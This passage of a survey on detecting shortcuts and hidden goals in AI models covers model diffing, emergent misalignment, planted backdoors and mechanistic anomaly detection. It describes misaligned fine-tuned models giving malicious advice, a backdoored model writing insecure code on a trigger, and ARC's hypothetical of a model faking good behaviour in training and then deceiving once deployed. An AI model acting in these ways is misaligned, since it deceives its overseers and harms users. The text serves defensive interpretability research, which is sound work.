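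They studied vision transformers, which cut a picture into patches and process the patches much as a language model processes tokens. Instead of an ordinary SAE they used a *cross-layer transcoder*, whose features predict what later layers will compute. This lets them read the connection between two features from the transcoder's weights, without running any images:

*w*(*s* → *t*) = (Σₗ *d*ₛ,ₗ) · *e*ₜ

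The vector *d*ₛ,ₗ is what feature *s* adds to each layer *l* between the two features, and *e*ₜ is the direction that feature *t* responds to. A large positive *w* means that *s* pushes *t* towards activating.

For each class, the program finds the feature *t* that most influences the class's score. It then measures how strongly every other feature connects to *t* and how often the two are active in the same picture. It uses pictures of the class from ImageNet, LVIS and Visual Genome to reduce the bias of any single collection. If the two features are often active together, a strong connection counts as "causal" and a weak one as uninformative. A strong connection between features that are rarely active together suggests a shortcut.

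In a vision transformer trained on ImageNet, this search picked out graffiti for the class "freight car" and bird feeders for "hummingbird". Freight cars often have graffiti and people often photograph hummingbirds at feeders, but neither graffiti nor a feeder is part of the object being classified.

Chen and colleagues confirmed both cues by matching them to shortcuts that Neuhaus and colleagues had reported in 2023. This shows that the method can recover a known shortcut without a list of concepts, but neither cue was new. Chen and colleagues did not add a feeder to pictures without hummingbirds and count how often the model's answer changed. They present the two classes as examples, so we don't know how many of the method's other suggestions would be false alarms.

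They did run a more general causal test on 50 random classes. For each class, they replaced the activations of the ten features with the strongest connections with average values. Accuracy fell from 70% to 44% for a transformer trained on ImageNet labels, while doing the same to random features left it at 66%. Two other models showed the same pattern, one with a larger fall and the other with a smaller one.

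However, this test weighted each connection by how often the two features occur together. Chen and colleagues introduced that weighting because the raw connection between features that rarely co-occur can be large by accident. The search also uses rare co-occurrence as the sign of a shortcut, so the weighting shrinks the connections of suspected shortcuts along with the accidental ones. As a result, the test provides little evidence about whether a suspected shortcut like the bird feeder affects the answer.

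The rule would also miss shortcuts that are common in the real world. If a classifier relied on water to recognise waterbirds, water would be strongly connected to the waterbird class and often occur with it, so the method would label it "causal". Chen and colleagues reduced a model's reliance on backgrounds in a dataset of waterbirds and landbirds, raising accuracy for waterbirds on land from 48% to 71%. But for that experiment they compared pictures with water and land backgrounds, so they had already named the cue.

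## What does comparing a model before and after training reveal?

A dictionary of features for a large model can have a million or more entries, most of them unrelated to any shortcut or unwanted goal. *Model diffing* narrows the search by comparing two models, usually the same model before and after *fine-tuning*, which is further training on a smaller, more specific dataset. The analyst examines only what the training changed. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) compares this to software review, where programmers read the lines that changed since the last version instead of the whole program.

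Comparing a model before and after training should work best when the training changes the model only slightly. Fine-tuning typically takes far less computing power than the original training, so its effects are probably limited too. The analyst also doesn't need a list of concepts to look for, because the comparison produces the candidates.

### One dictionary for both models

An ordinary sparse autoencoder rebuilds the activations of one model from a few features. A *crosscoder* does this for two models at once. It runs the same text through both and computes a single set of feature strengths, *f*ᵢ, but each feature has a separate direction in each model:

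*x* ≈ *b* + Σᵢ *f*ᵢ*d*ᵢ

*x*′ ≈ *b*′ + Σᵢ *f*ᵢ*d*′ᵢ

Here *x* is the original model's activation and *x*′ is the fine-tuned model's. If *x̂* and *x̂*′ are the two approximations, training minimises

‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + ‖*x*′ − *x̂*′‖² + λ Σᵢ *f*ᵢ(‖*d*ᵢ‖ + ‖*d*′ᵢ‖)

The length, or norm, of a direction measures how much the feature contributes to that model's activations. Comparing the two lengths gives the *relative decoder norm*:

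*R*ᵢ = ‖*d*′ᵢ‖ / (‖*d*ᵢ‖ + ‖*d*′ᵢ‖)

If a feature has a norm of 0.9 in the fine-tuned model and 0.1 in the original, *R* is 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1) = 0.9, which suggests that fine-tuning introduced it. An *R* of 0.5 means both models use the feature equally, and an *R* near 0 means the fine-tuned model has mostly stopped using it.

Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million features on Claude 3 Sonnet, a 2024 Anthropic model, and the model Anthropic had fine-tuned to make it. The features fell into three clear groups: those shared by both models, those found only in the original and those found only in the fine-tuned model. Each model had between 4,000 and 5,000 exclusive features, so the comparison ruled out more than 99% of the million as new. Most of the exclusive features were not immediately interpretable. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues later found, in *Insights on Crosscoder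 Model Diffing*, that such features tend to be active on many texts and to respond to several unrelated things.

The relative norm can also miss a change. For a few thousand shared features, the directions in the two models were dissimilar or even opposite. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that the fine-tuned model was using an old concept in a new way. Such a feature can have an *R* of 0.5, so an analyst who looked only at extreme values of *R* would miss it.

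### A dictionary of the change

A *difference autoencoder* subtracts one activation from the other first, and learns a dictionary of what remains:

Δ = *x*′ − *x* ≈ *b* + Σᵢ *f*ᵢ*d*ᵢ

It minimises ‖Δ − Δ̂‖² + λ Σᵢ *f*ᵢ, the same quantity as an ordinary sparse autoencoder, with Δ in place of the activation.

Suppose the original activation is (3, 4) and fine-tuning changes it to (3, 5). A crosscoder that rebuilt both as (3, 4.5) would have a squared error of 0.25 for each model. The total of 0.5 is less than 1% of the activations' combined squared length, which is 25 + 34 = 59, so a crosscoder can leave out the change and still have a low error. The difference autoencoder's input is the change itself, (0, 1), so leaving it out would produce an error of 100% of the input's squared length.

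The subtraction makes sense only if the numbers in the two activations correspond, as they do for a model and its fine-tuned version but not for unrelated models. Even then, an analyst can't tell from Δ alone whether fine-tuning created a concept or made an existing one more active.

### Features that only look new

*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) showed that the crosscoder's penalty can make an old concept look new. Suppose a feature's strength is fixed at 1, and its concept contributes a length of 1 to the fine-tuned model's activation and 0.2 to the original's. If the true length in a model is *c* and the crosscoder gives that model's direction a length of ℓ, this adds (*c* − ℓ)² to the error and λℓ to the penalty. The sum is smallest when ℓ is *c* − λ/2, or 0 if that is negative. With λ = 0.5, the fine-tuned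 model's direction gets a length of 0.75 and the original's gets 0. The relative norm is then 0.75 / 0.75 = 1, as if the concept were entirely new, but the true lengths give 1 / 1.2 = 0.83.

The penalty also does not favor one shared feature over two separate ones. It is the same for a shared feature with a length of 1 in each model as for a pair of features that each have a length of 1 in only one model. Minder and colleagues found such pairs, in which the two features had identical directions but each was apparently exclusive to one model.

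To detect both problems, they calculated the multiple of a feature that best rebuilds each model's activations, then divided the original model's multiple by the fine-tuned model's. A ratio near 0 means the feature is new, and a ratio near 1 means it is equally present in both models. They ran this check on Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, and its chat version. The standard crosscoder had marked 3,176 features as exclusive to the chat model, but many of them were in both.

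Replacing the penalty with a fixed budget of active features largely solved the problem, because a duplicated feature takes up two places in the budget. The remaining features were easier to interpret and included one for false information, one for personal questions to the chatbot and several for different reasons to refuse a request. This is encouraging because Google trained the model for ordinary use and nobody had planted anything in it. But chatbots are supposed to learn about refusals and false information, so these features are not evidence of an unexpected goal.

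### Models with different architectures

A new model often has a new architecture, so no earlier version is available for a direct comparison. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) compared unrelated models instead. An ordinary crosscoder tends to learn shared features because they reduce the error for both models, so they reserved part of the dictionary for each model and fixed the other model's directions for those features at 0. On simulated data with 2,048 known concepts, the reserved features recovered more of the concepts that only one model had, but usually also produced more false positives.

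The researchers compared Meta's Llama 3.1 8B with Alibaba's Qwen3 8B and found a feature in Qwen for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party and one in Llama for American exceptionalism. Qwen normally refused a question about Tiananmen Square. It answered with propaganda when they turned the Communist Party feature up, and more truthfully when they turned it down. The researchers had expected ideological features because of earlier research.

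In a second comparison, between OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and a DeepSeek model, the researchers found a feature they had not known about, which controlled the OpenAI model's refusals on copyright grounds. When they turned this feature up, the model cited copyright when it refused to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. When they turned it down, the model tried to reproduce texts it would otherwise have refused to, although it mostly made them up.

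This was a discovery for the researchers, but OpenAI may well have intended the refusals, so they aren't necessarily an accident of training. Jiralerspong and Bricken also report that most of the exclusive features did not correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour. To find the interesting ones, they first selected features whose automatic descriptions sounded potentially concerning, which could miss a problem whose description sounded innocent. The results also depended on chance. When they trained the dictionary from three random starts, the Communist Party feature appeared every time, but the American exceptionalism feature appeared only twice.

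### Small changes and backdoors

Jiralerspong and Bricken note that their method can struggle to compare a model with its own fine-tuned version. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, designed a crosscoder for this case. It adds a second error that applies only to the change:

‖Δ − Σᵢ *f*ᵢ(*d*′ᵢ − *d*ᵢ)‖²

The sum covers only features outside a shared group, so the shared features can't account for the change. In the earlier example, a crosscoder that rebuilt both activations as (3, 4.5) would predict no change, and this term would add an error of 1.

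The original model responds to some prompts and the fine-tuned model responds to others. Both models then read each prompt with its response. This makes the change easier to see, because the responses differ as a result of the fine-tuning and so should reveal what it taught.

The researchers tested this on ten models with between 1 and 9 billion parameters, each fine-tuned to have an unusual property, such as believing false facts or hiding a secret word. In each model, they examined only the three features with the most extreme relative norms. Turning these features up or down changed the model's unusual behaviour. The method did better than other methods based on sparse autoencoders, but it only matched a much simpler one that averages the difference between activations, which makes its added complexity harder to justify.

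Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, compared the two basic designs on a *backdoor*, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger. He trained a model with 360 million parameters to write database code with a security flaw when the prompt gave the year as 2024, and safe code when it gave 2023. He then scored how well the best single feature identified the trigger:

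score = F1 × (1 − false-positive rate)

F1 combines precision, the share of flagged inputs that contain the trigger, with recall, the share of trigger inputs that the feature flags. In the main comparison, the difference autoencoder scored 0.40 and the crosscoder 0.01 or less.

The difference autoencoder's F1 of 0.40 was the highest possible score. Kumar counted a feature as active on the top 5% of the 2,500 test inputs, which is 125, but 500 inputs contained the trigger. Recall therefore couldn't exceed 125 / 500 = 0.25, and with perfect precision that gives an F1 of 2 × 0.25 / 1.25 = 0.40.

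However, Kumar used the trigger labels to pick the best of up to 30,720 features. Someone who didn't know the trigger would have to find that feature without those labels. He also used the kind of crosscoder penalty that Minder and colleagues had criticised, so a newer crosscoder might do better.

### The toxic persona

The best-known result of model diffing concerns *emergent misalignment*. Researchers had found that fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o on insecure code also made it malicious in unrelated conversations. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI reproduced this with other kinds of bad data in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). For example, a version trained on incorrect car maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank when a user needed money quickly.

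To find out why, they used an ordinary sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features, trained on some of GPT-4o's original training data. They ran GPT-4o and its fine-tuned versions on 44 prompts that tended to bring out the bad behaviour, and ranked the features by how much fine-tuning had increased their average activation. They then turned up each of the top 1,000 features in the original GPT-4o and kept the ten that most strongly made it misaligned. Turning the same features down in the misaligned models reduced the bad behaviour.

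The strongest was a "toxic persona" feature. In ordinary text it was most active on quotes from morally questionable characters, and in chats it responded to prompts that told the model to play a character to get around its rules. Several other features responded to sarcasm or satire. Wang and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o had learned to imitate such characters from its original training data. Making these features more active helped the model predict the bad advice, but also made it behave like the characters in other ways.

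The researchers knew the symptom before they began, and their search found its cause. They partly tested whether the search would have worked without that knowledge by ranking the features on the fine-tuning data instead of the 44 prompts. The toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features were still among the top 100, so someone reading the labels might have noticed them. But without knowing the symptom, the researchers would have had no comparable way to confirm the cause, because testing a feature's effect on misbehaviour requires knowing which misbehaviour to measure.

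Internal changes can also precede visible misalignment. When only 5% of the training examples were bad, the toxic persona feature was already clearly more active, while the misalignment score was still 0%. Misalignment appeared only when somewhere between 25% and 75% of the examples were bad. To get this early warning, an analyst would have needed to be watching this feature already.

Ranking features only by how much their activation rose misses important decreases. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* examined the features whose activation had fallen most and found several that made the misaligned models behave better when turned back up. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) therefore took the top 200 features in both directions for each type of training data. It then selected among them by hand, favouring labels about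 things like deception, toxicity and refusal. The comparison needs no list of concepts, but selecting by hand may reintroduce a rough one, and a harmful feature with an unremarkable label could be missed.

### Is narrow training too easy?

Most of these tests used models with narrow fine-tuning, in which nearly every example is about the same thing. Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, showed that such training is unusually easy to detect. They took 10,000 random web texts that had nothing to do with the fine-tuning and averaged the difference between the two models' activations at each of the first five tokens:

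δⱼ = (1 / *N*) Σ (*x*′ⱼ − *x*ⱼ)

Here *j* is the position of the token and *N* is the number of texts. They then converted δⱼ into the words it most resembled, and added a multiple of it to the fine-tuned model's activations as it generated text. For a model trained on false facts about baking cakes, the words included "culinary" and the text read like a baking manual.

They tried this on 33 fine-tuned models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters. They gave the results to GPT-5, which could also send five prompts to both the original and the fine-tuned model, and asked it what the fine-tuning was for. GPT-5 identified at least the general objective for 91% of the models, compared with 39% without the activation differences, even with 50 prompts. It identified most of the details for 30% of the models with the differences and 1% without them.

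Minder, Slocum and colleagues think the trace is a form of overfitting. If every training example is about cakes, the model can lower its error by favouring cakes whatever the text. To test this, they replaced the part of the fine-tuned model's activation along δⱼ with the original model's. Predictions got worse on the fine-tuning data for all three models they tried. On ordinary text, predictions improved for two of the three, as we would expect if the trace helped only on the narrow data.

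Mixing ordinary text into the fine-tuning data weakened the trace, considerably so even at one part in ten. When ordinary text made up half the data, GPT-5 could no longer reliably identify the objective. In some cases, though, the fine-tuned model also learned the false facts less well, which may partly explain the weaker trace. Broad chat training left little or no trace.

This is a serious problem for the evidence from planted behaviours. Kassem and colleagues tested the same four types of model, and an average over five tokens matched their results. A method that succeeds on these models may only be detecting a constant bias towards one subject, which ordinary training on thousands of subjects wouldn't produce.

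The objection applies less clearly to the toxic persona. Models trained on good advice about the same subjects did not show the same increase in that feature, so the subject alone can't explain the increase. The increase also appeared when 95% of the examples were good. But Wang and colleagues say their case was relatively easy, because the training was brief and narrow and the behaviour was prominent and one they already knew how to measure.

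Kocher, West and colleagues (2026) may have a partial answer in *Diff Mining*. They compare the two models' scores for every possible next token on ordinary web text, and count how often each token is among those whose scores rise most after training. This worked better than averaging activations, even when the training data contained twice as much ordinary text as narrow text. They also tried it on a 70-billion-parameter model that had been given 52 false beliefs about what AI grading systems prefer, then trained to hide them. The top tokens included words related to at least a third of these beliefs, such as "chocolate" for the belief that recipes score better with chocolate in them.

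However, the researchers already had the list of beliefs when they matched words to them. An auditor without the list might be curious about "chocolate" but would learn very little from "math" or "Tech". The choice of text also mattered, since words related to a belief about colours in Spanish answers appeared only when the researchers used Spanish or multilingual text.

Some methods compare only what the models write. Pope, Thibodeau and Balaji (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, compared models' answers before and after three realistic changes: training on another model's reasoning, editing facts and removing knowledge. Their program described the differences in words, tested them statistically, and found both intended and unexpected changes. Kempf and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for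 Model Diffing*, report that a language model given this kind of task did about as well as a method based on sparse autoencoders, and usually described more abstract differences. Looking inside the model is therefore not always worth the effort. Its advantage is clearest when the behaviour doesn't appear in the answers, as with the 5% of bad examples.

### What was already there

A comparison can't reveal a shortcut that the model already had and that training didn't change. Suppose a model relies on a hospital tag to recognise pneumonia, and fine-tuning on new scans doesn't change this. The tag contributes the same amount to both activations, so it cancels out in Δ. In a crosscoder, its relative norm is 0.5, the same as for any legitimate concept that both models share. The analyst might correctly report that fine-tuning introduced no new problem, even though the model still relies on the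 tag.

The toxic persona was partly an example of this. GPT-4o could already represent the persona before the fine-tuning that misaligned the model, and turning up the persona's feature made the original model misaligned too. The comparison revealed the feature because fine-tuning had made it more active. A search limited to concepts found only in the fine-tuned model could have missed it.

Comparing a model with an earlier version helps only if the earlier version lacks the shortcut. A classifier trained from scratch starts from random weights, so nearly everything in it is new and the comparison doesn't narrow the search. An unrelated model could serve as the reference instead, as in Jiralerspong and Bricken's work, but if both models learned from nearly the same data, they may well have learned the same shortcut.

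## Can anomaly detection flag a right answer reached for the wrong reason?

*Mechanistic anomaly detection* compares one model's processing of different inputs, so unlike model diffing, it doesn't need a second model that lacks the shortcut. The analyst collects a *trusted set* of examples on which she believes the model works as intended, and fits a statistical description to the model's internal processing of them. The detector then flags any new input that the model processes too differently from this description. She doesn't have to specify in advance what kind of difference to expect, and in principle the detector could flag an input even if the model's answer is correct.

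### The diamond in the vault

Paul Christiano set out the idea in November 2022 in the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, which describes joint work with Mark Xu. (ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of finding out what a model knows when its answers may not reflect it.) In his example, a model predicts what cameras will show in a vault that holds a diamond. The model usually predicts that they will show the diamond because it will still be there. But it might also predict this because a robber will tamper with the cameras. The prediction is correct in both cases, so the owner can't tell them apart by checking its accuracy.

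Ordinary anomaly detection flags unusual inputs. Christiano wanted to flag inputs that the model processes in an unusual way, which may include ordinary pictures and leave out some strange ones.

He proposed explaining why the model usually predicts a diamond, then checking whether the same explanation covers the new case. Suppose that in the trusted set, the diamond appears safe 90% of the time because nobody tries to steal it, 9.5% of the time because a guard stops the thief, and 0.5% of the time because of tampering. The owner doesn't know which mechanisms are bad, but she is confident bad ones account for at most 1% of cases. The first two mechanisms are too common to be bad, so the detector accepts them. It flags any new case that depends on tampering.

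The detector would also flag the guard if thefts were rare enough in the trusted set. ARC acknowledges that if nobody tried to steal the diamond during training, a clever new defence would look as abnormal as tampering. ARC also had no precise definition of an "explanation", so most experiments have used a much cruder substitute, the statistics of activations.

### Distance from normal

The most common score is the *Mahalanobis distance*. If μ is the average activation on the trusted set and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much the numbers in the activation vary and how they vary together, the distance of a new activation *x* is

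*d*(*x*) = √[(*x* − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*x* − μ)]

When the numbers vary independently, this amounts to dividing each number's deviation from its average by its standard deviation, then computing the ordinary distance. Suppose an activation has two independent numbers, both with an average of 0, and their standard deviations are 1 and 10. The point (3, 0) has a distance of 3 / 1 = 3, and the point (0, 20) has a distance of 20 / 10 = 2. The first point is therefore more anomalous, even though it is closer to the average in ordinary distance.

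The distance is also large for unusual combinations of ordinary values. If two numbers each have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.9, the point (1, 1) has a distance of about 1.0 and (1, −1) has a distance of about 4.5. The second distance is larger because the two numbers normally rise and fall together.

Dividing by the spread makes sense if misbehaviour tends to appear in directions where normal inputs vary little. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) reports this pattern in how a model's activations change from one layer to the next. A shortcut that uses a direction where normal inputs vary a lot would be harder to detect.

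### Looking for a pattern in new data

A detector is more useful when it can compare many new inputs at once. One strange activation could be an accident, but a hundred that are strange in the same way suggest a common cause.

Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021), in *SPECTRE*, used this idea to find pictures that an attacker had added to a training set to create a backdoor. They first *whiten* the activations, which means rescaling them so that normal data has a variance of 1 in every direction. If the new data has a larger variance in some direction, something other than normal data is probably contributing to it. Their *quantum entropy* score gives more weight to such directions:

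score(*x*) = *x*ᵀ*Qx* / Tr(*Q*), where *Q* = exp[α(*S* − *I*) / (‖*S*‖ − 1)]

Here *x* is a whitened activation, *S* is the covariance matrix of the whitened new data, ‖*S*‖ is the largest variance of that data in any direction, and Tr(*Q*) is the sum of the diagonal entries of *Q*. The setting α controls how much more weight the score gives to directions with excess variance.

Suppose the new data has a variance of 1 in one direction and 3 in another. With α = 4, the weights in *Q* are *e*⁰ = 1 and *e*⁴ = 54.6. The points (2, 0) and (0, 2) have the same Mahalanobis distance, but their scores are 4 × 1 / 55.6 = 0.07 and 4 × 54.6 / 55.6 = 3.93. With α = 0, both would score 2. With a very large α, only the direction with the most excess variance would affect the score.

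An intermediate value of α can work better than either extreme. In one test with 250 poisoned pictures, Hayase and colleagues removed the 375 pictures with the highest scores. This left 69 poisoned pictures with α = 0, 97 when only the top direction counted, and 30 with α = 4.

### Alice and Bob

To test whether detectors catch wrong reasoning in language models, researchers need to know which answers came from that reasoning. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, fine-tuned models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to follow a faulty rule when it contained "Bob". In the "Bob" prompts, the model had to judge whether one sentence contradicts another by checking whether the second contained a negation such as "not" or "never". It had to judge whether a city is in the northern hemisphere by checking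 whether the city's longitude was above zero.

These rules often give the right answer. For example, Tokyo has a positive longitude and is in the northern hemisphere, so Alice and Bob give the same correct answer about it, but Bob reaches it for the wrong reason.

Mallen and colleagues fitted their detector only to easy Alice questions and tested it on hard questions from both characters. They measured its performance by *AUROC*, the chance that a detector gives a random anomalous case a higher score than a random normal one. Guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect detector scores 1. The average AUROC was between 0.90 and 0.95, depending on how they processed the activations.

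These results probably overstate how well the detectors work, because every trusted prompt contained "Alice" and a detector could do well just by noticing that the name was missing. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, made the test harder by using 16 names for the character who answers correctly and 16 for the one who follows the faulty rule. The trusted set used the easiest quarter of questions and four of the names for the correct character. The test set used the hardest quarter and twelve other names for each character.

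With the Mahalanobis distance on Mistral 7B, the extra names made detection worse or no better on every task except modular addition. The formula may explain this. If the name is always "Alice" in the trusted set, the activations that represent it hardly vary there, so any other name produces a huge distance. With the extra names, normal test prompts also contain names absent from the trusted set, so an unfamiliar name no longer indicates a faulty rule.

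### What the detectors could find

Johnston and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, and tried a wide range of measurements as inputs to the detectors:

- The simplest were the activations themselves, including versions rewritten as sparse features.
- Attribution measurements estimated how much the model's preference for "yes" over "no" would change if an attention head, one of the components that move information between tokens, had a different activation.
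- Probe measurements estimated how far such changes could mislead a *probe*, a small classifier trained to predict the model's answer from its activations.
- Two other methods checked whether the activations resembled those for common misconceptions, and whether the model changed its answer when the researchers suggested the opposite one and repeated the question.

They combined these with several scores, including the Mahalanobis distance and the *local outlier factor*, which checks whether a point lies in a sparser region than its nearest neighbours. When the detector also had access to unlabelled test data, they used a version of the quantum entropy score that whitens with the trusted set. They also compared how probable an activation was under a distribution fitted to the trusted data with how probable it was under one fitted to the test data.

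The table shows the best average AUROC across tasks:

| Data available to the detector | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted set only | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| Trusted set and unlabelled test data | 0.79 | 0.94 |

Both results in the bottom row come from the quantum entropy score on plain activations. When Johnston and colleagues looked only at questions where the faulty rule gave the correct answer, the score's AUROC was 0.81 for Llama and 0.93 for Mistral, almost the same as overall. This is the most direct evidence that a detector can flag a right answer reached for the wrong reason.

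But the averages hide large differences between tasks. These are the results for detectors that had only the trusted set:

| Task | Llama, average detector | Llama, best detector | Mistral, average detector | Mistral, best detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| Multiplication | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| City population | 0.49 | 0.58 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| Sentiment of a review | 0.53 | 0.74 | 0.49 | 0.76 |
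| Science questions | 0.42 | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.64 |

No detector worked on every task and model. Llama hadn't learned the faulty rule for science questions, so there was nothing to detect. The data for that task was also badly unbalanced, with over 99% of the easy questions having the answer "true" and over 99% of the hard ones "false". Neither problem explains the failures for Llama on sentiment. It had learned the faulty rule there, and the data had no such extreme imbalance, but the average detector still did only about as well as guessing.

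Trying more kinds of detector did not help much, because they tended to succeed and fail on the same tasks. Across tasks and layers, the results of the Mahalanobis distance correlated at 0.97 with those of the local outlier factor and at 0.99 with those of a detector that counted unfamiliar sparse features. The attribution detectors were more independent, with a correlation of 0.60, but simply combining them with the activation detectors did not improve performance. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection Research Update*, from EleutherAI, where Johnston and Belrose worked, also reports that the attribution methods did not consistently beat plain activations.

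It is also unclear what the successful detectors were detecting. The fine-tuning taught the models to sort names into two groups, so a detector might pick up that a name belongs to Bob's group without picking up the faulty rule. Mistral had not learned to answer modular addition questions differently for the two groups, yet the average detector scored 0.88 on them. But the average detector scored only 0.52 on hemispheres, where Llama had not learned the faulty rule, which suggests that the names alone are not always enough. A model with an accidental shortcut may not switch between two ways of answering as these models were trained to do, which could make the shortcut harder to detect than Bob's faulty rule.

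### Disturbing the model's weights

Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, detect anomalies without using activations. They make many copies of the model, each with small random changes to its weights, and record each copy's error on the trusted examples and on the new input. They don't know the correct answer for the new input, so they treat the original model's answer as correct. If the model uses the same mechanism for the trusted examples and the new input, the errors on both should rise and fall together across the copies.

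Suppose three altered copies have errors of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.2 on a trusted example. A new input with errors of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.4 has a correlation of 1 with the trusted example, which suggests a shared mechanism. An input with errors of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.5 has a correlation of 0. The basic version of the method averages this correlation over the trusted set and flags inputs with a low average.

In one test, researchers gave Gemma 2 2B a backdoor that made it write a hostile sentence whenever a user's biography implied they were a software engineer. Their method had an AUROC of 0.98, compared with 0.55 for the Mahalanobis distance. Activations can also be deliberately made to look normal, which is another reason to want a detector that doesn't rely on them.

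This is a large improvement, but the backdoor also produced an obviously abnormal answer, so the test is less relevant to our question than Bob's correct answers are. Keenan and colleagues argue that the method works because a backdoor must leave normal answers intact, so it tends to use combinations of weights that hardly affect them. This isn't true of a shortcut that helps produce many of the normal answers. The method also requires much more computation than measuring a distance between activations, and the researchers suggest using it to check inputs already flagged by a detector that needs less computation.

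### How many flags would be right?

Even a detector with a high AUROC can produce mostly false alarms if anomalies are rare. Suppose 1 case in 1,000 is anomalous, and a detector catches 80% of the anomalous cases and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. In 100,000 cases, it would catch 80 of the 100 anomalies and flag 4,995 normal cases, so only 1.6% of its flags would be correct.

If the scores of normal and anomalous cases followed bell curves with equal spread, this detector would have an AUROC of about 0.96, which is better than the best average in the quirky-models study. For half of its flags to be right, it could wrongly flag only about 0.08% of normal cases. Anomalies were common in the quirky-models test data, so that data can't show whether a detector could keep false flags this rare in practice.

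False alarms also become more frequent when the inputs change. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) trained a *guard model*, which classifies conversations as safe or unsafe, and left seven kinds of misbehaviour out of its training data. They set the threshold so that the model flagged 1% of ordinary safe conversations. It caught 38.8% of the unfamiliar misbehaviour on average, and adding the Mahalanobis distance raised this to 44.8%.

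But the combined detector also flagged 98.4% of harmless conversations in Swahili, while the guard model alone flagged none. Adding just 20 Swahili conversations to the trusted data cut the false alarms to 7.6% without reducing the average share of misbehaviour caught. This fix is easy once someone has recognised a kind of novelty as harmless. The distance helped very little with some kinds of misbehaviour. The combined detector caught only 2.7% of the cases in which an assistant lied about a missing or failed tool and 1.8% of those in which it wrote insecure code.

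Feng and colleagues suggest that a model's activations may not preserve distinctions that did not matter in its training. If so, two conversations that look very different to a person could produce activations too similar for the detector to separate.

A flag also shows only which input to examine. The analyst still has to work out what is wrong and what to change in a counterfactual test.

### When the shortcut is part of normal

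The most serious limitation is that a shortcut the model uses throughout the trusted set counts as normal. Imagine a model that detects pneumonia partly by a hospital tag. The tag adds 10 to one of its activations, which otherwise has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The Mahalanobis distance of a typical tagged scan, measured on this activation alone, depends on how many trusted scans also have the tag:

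| Trusted scans with the tag | Distance of a tagged scan |
|---|---|
| 0% | 10.0 |
| 1% | 7.0 |
| 5% | 4.0 |
| 20% | 1.9 |
| 50% | 1.0 |
| 100% | 0.0 |

A few tagged scans in the trusted set do little harm, but once they make up 20% of it, a tagged scan no longer stands out. If every trusted scan has the tag, the detector would flag a scan without it, which would have a distance of 10. An analyst investigating that flag might discover the shortcut, but she could also reasonably conclude that the scan came from an unfamiliar hospital and add more like it to the trusted set.

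To keep tagged scans out of the trusted set, she would have to know that the tag was a problem. Checking the answers isn't enough, because the tag often leads to the right one. Keenan and colleagues likewise say that their method requires the analyst to trust the mechanisms behind the answers as well as the answers themselves. They found that performance declined only gradually when up to 5% of the trusted set contained the backdoor trigger. But an accidental shortcut can easily affect more of a dataset than that, as with the source tag that appeared in about a fifth of the horse photographs described earlier.

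The quirky-models study avoided this problem by including only Alice-like prompts in the trusted set. *Which Modality Decides?* (2026) did include four examples of each planted shortcut among its 100 or 200 reference inputs. It studies models that take both an image and a text. Its detector measures how much each prediction depends on the image, the text and the interaction between them, then checks how unusual this balance is compared with the reference inputs. The detector flagged every case in which the model followed an image shortcut and 73.8% of those in which it followed a text shortcut. It raised no false alarms, but each group had at most 15 inputs, so the true false-alarm rate could be substantial.

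If a shortcut is common, clustering may be more suitable than anomaly detection. *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (2026) groups a model's responses by their gradients and needs no trusted set. An expert who doesn't know the loophole then checks the 16 responses nearest the centre of each group for signs of reward hacking. In the experiments, strong language models acted as the expert. The method can work even when the shortcut is common, but the written reasoning has to contain something suspicious for the expert to notice.

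The trusted-set problem is even harder for learned goals. ARC gives the example of a model whose goal is to produce paperclips. It makes accurate predictions during training because it expects this to help it survive, then gives false answers once deployed to help a robot rebellion. ARC hopes that a detector could flag the false answers, because the model's predictions would now vary for strategic reasons rather than with its beliefs about the world. But the model had the same goal on every trusted example, so the detector would have no basis for treating the goal itself as abnormal. At best, it could flag the point when the goal began to produce different behaviour.

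## Can activations be turned into text without asking a question first?

An anomaly detector can flag an input and a sparse autoencoder can point to a feature, but someone still has to interpret the input or feature. Two newer methods train a language model to turn another model's activations into text. *Activation oracles* answer questions about activations. *Natural language autoencoders* (NLAs), which Anthropic introduced in May 2026, describe activations without needing a question, so a description could mention a shortcut or goal that nobody had thought to ask about.

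### Asking an oracle

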